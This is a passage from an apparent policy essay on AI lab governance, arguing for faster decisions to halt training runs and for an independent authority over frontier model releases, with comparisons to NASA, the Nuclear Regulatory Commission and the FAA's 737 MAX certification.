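The new system shortens the time between an order to stop and its effect, but not the time people take to give the order, which is when competition can influence them. If staff spent most of the two and a half hours in September deciding what the alert meant, a faster switch would have saved very little time. OpenAI could learn how long these decisions take by recording when each alert arrives, when someone first proposes stopping and when the order comes. It could also promise not to penalize anyone for halting a run over a false alarm, because a false alarm now interrupts very expensive work and staff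 will remember who caused it.

### Independent authority in other industries

Some industries have dealt with this problem by taking certain decisions away from the people responsible for the schedule. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the accident investigation board recommended that NASA create a separate engineering authority to control all waivers of technical requirements. The authority would have its own funding and no responsibility for schedules or costs, so a manager who wanted to fly with a known fault would have to convince someone who gained nothing from an early launch.

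The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants and can order a plant to shut down. The inspectors' daily work resembles that of embedded evaluators, but the plant's owner does not choose the inspectors, decide how long they stay or edit their reports.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a group with both detailed knowledge of its models and the power to refuse a release. OpenAI's board committee can halt a release, but its part-time members largely depend on staff to tell them what is wrong. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer knows far more about the models but can't decide alone.

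A regulator's formal independence can also weaken in practice. The US Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing employees, partly because they understood the aircraft best. An AI regulator would be tempted to do the same, since most people who understand frontier models work or have worked for the companies that build them.

An outside authority also makes a company less likely to lose its lead by being cautious. Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company would only "change who the front-runner is" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). That objection does not apply to a rule that binds every competitor, at least within one country. A company waiting for the tester's two-week check would lose no ground to its domestic rivals, because they would have to wait too. Chinese developers might still gain ground, but Amodei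 estimates that they are usually no more than six to twelve months behind.

According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own body of this sort, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. If all three follow the same standards, none of them falls behind the others by being careful. Whether this works depends largely on whether a member can leave, or rewrite a standard that puts it at a disadvantage, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.
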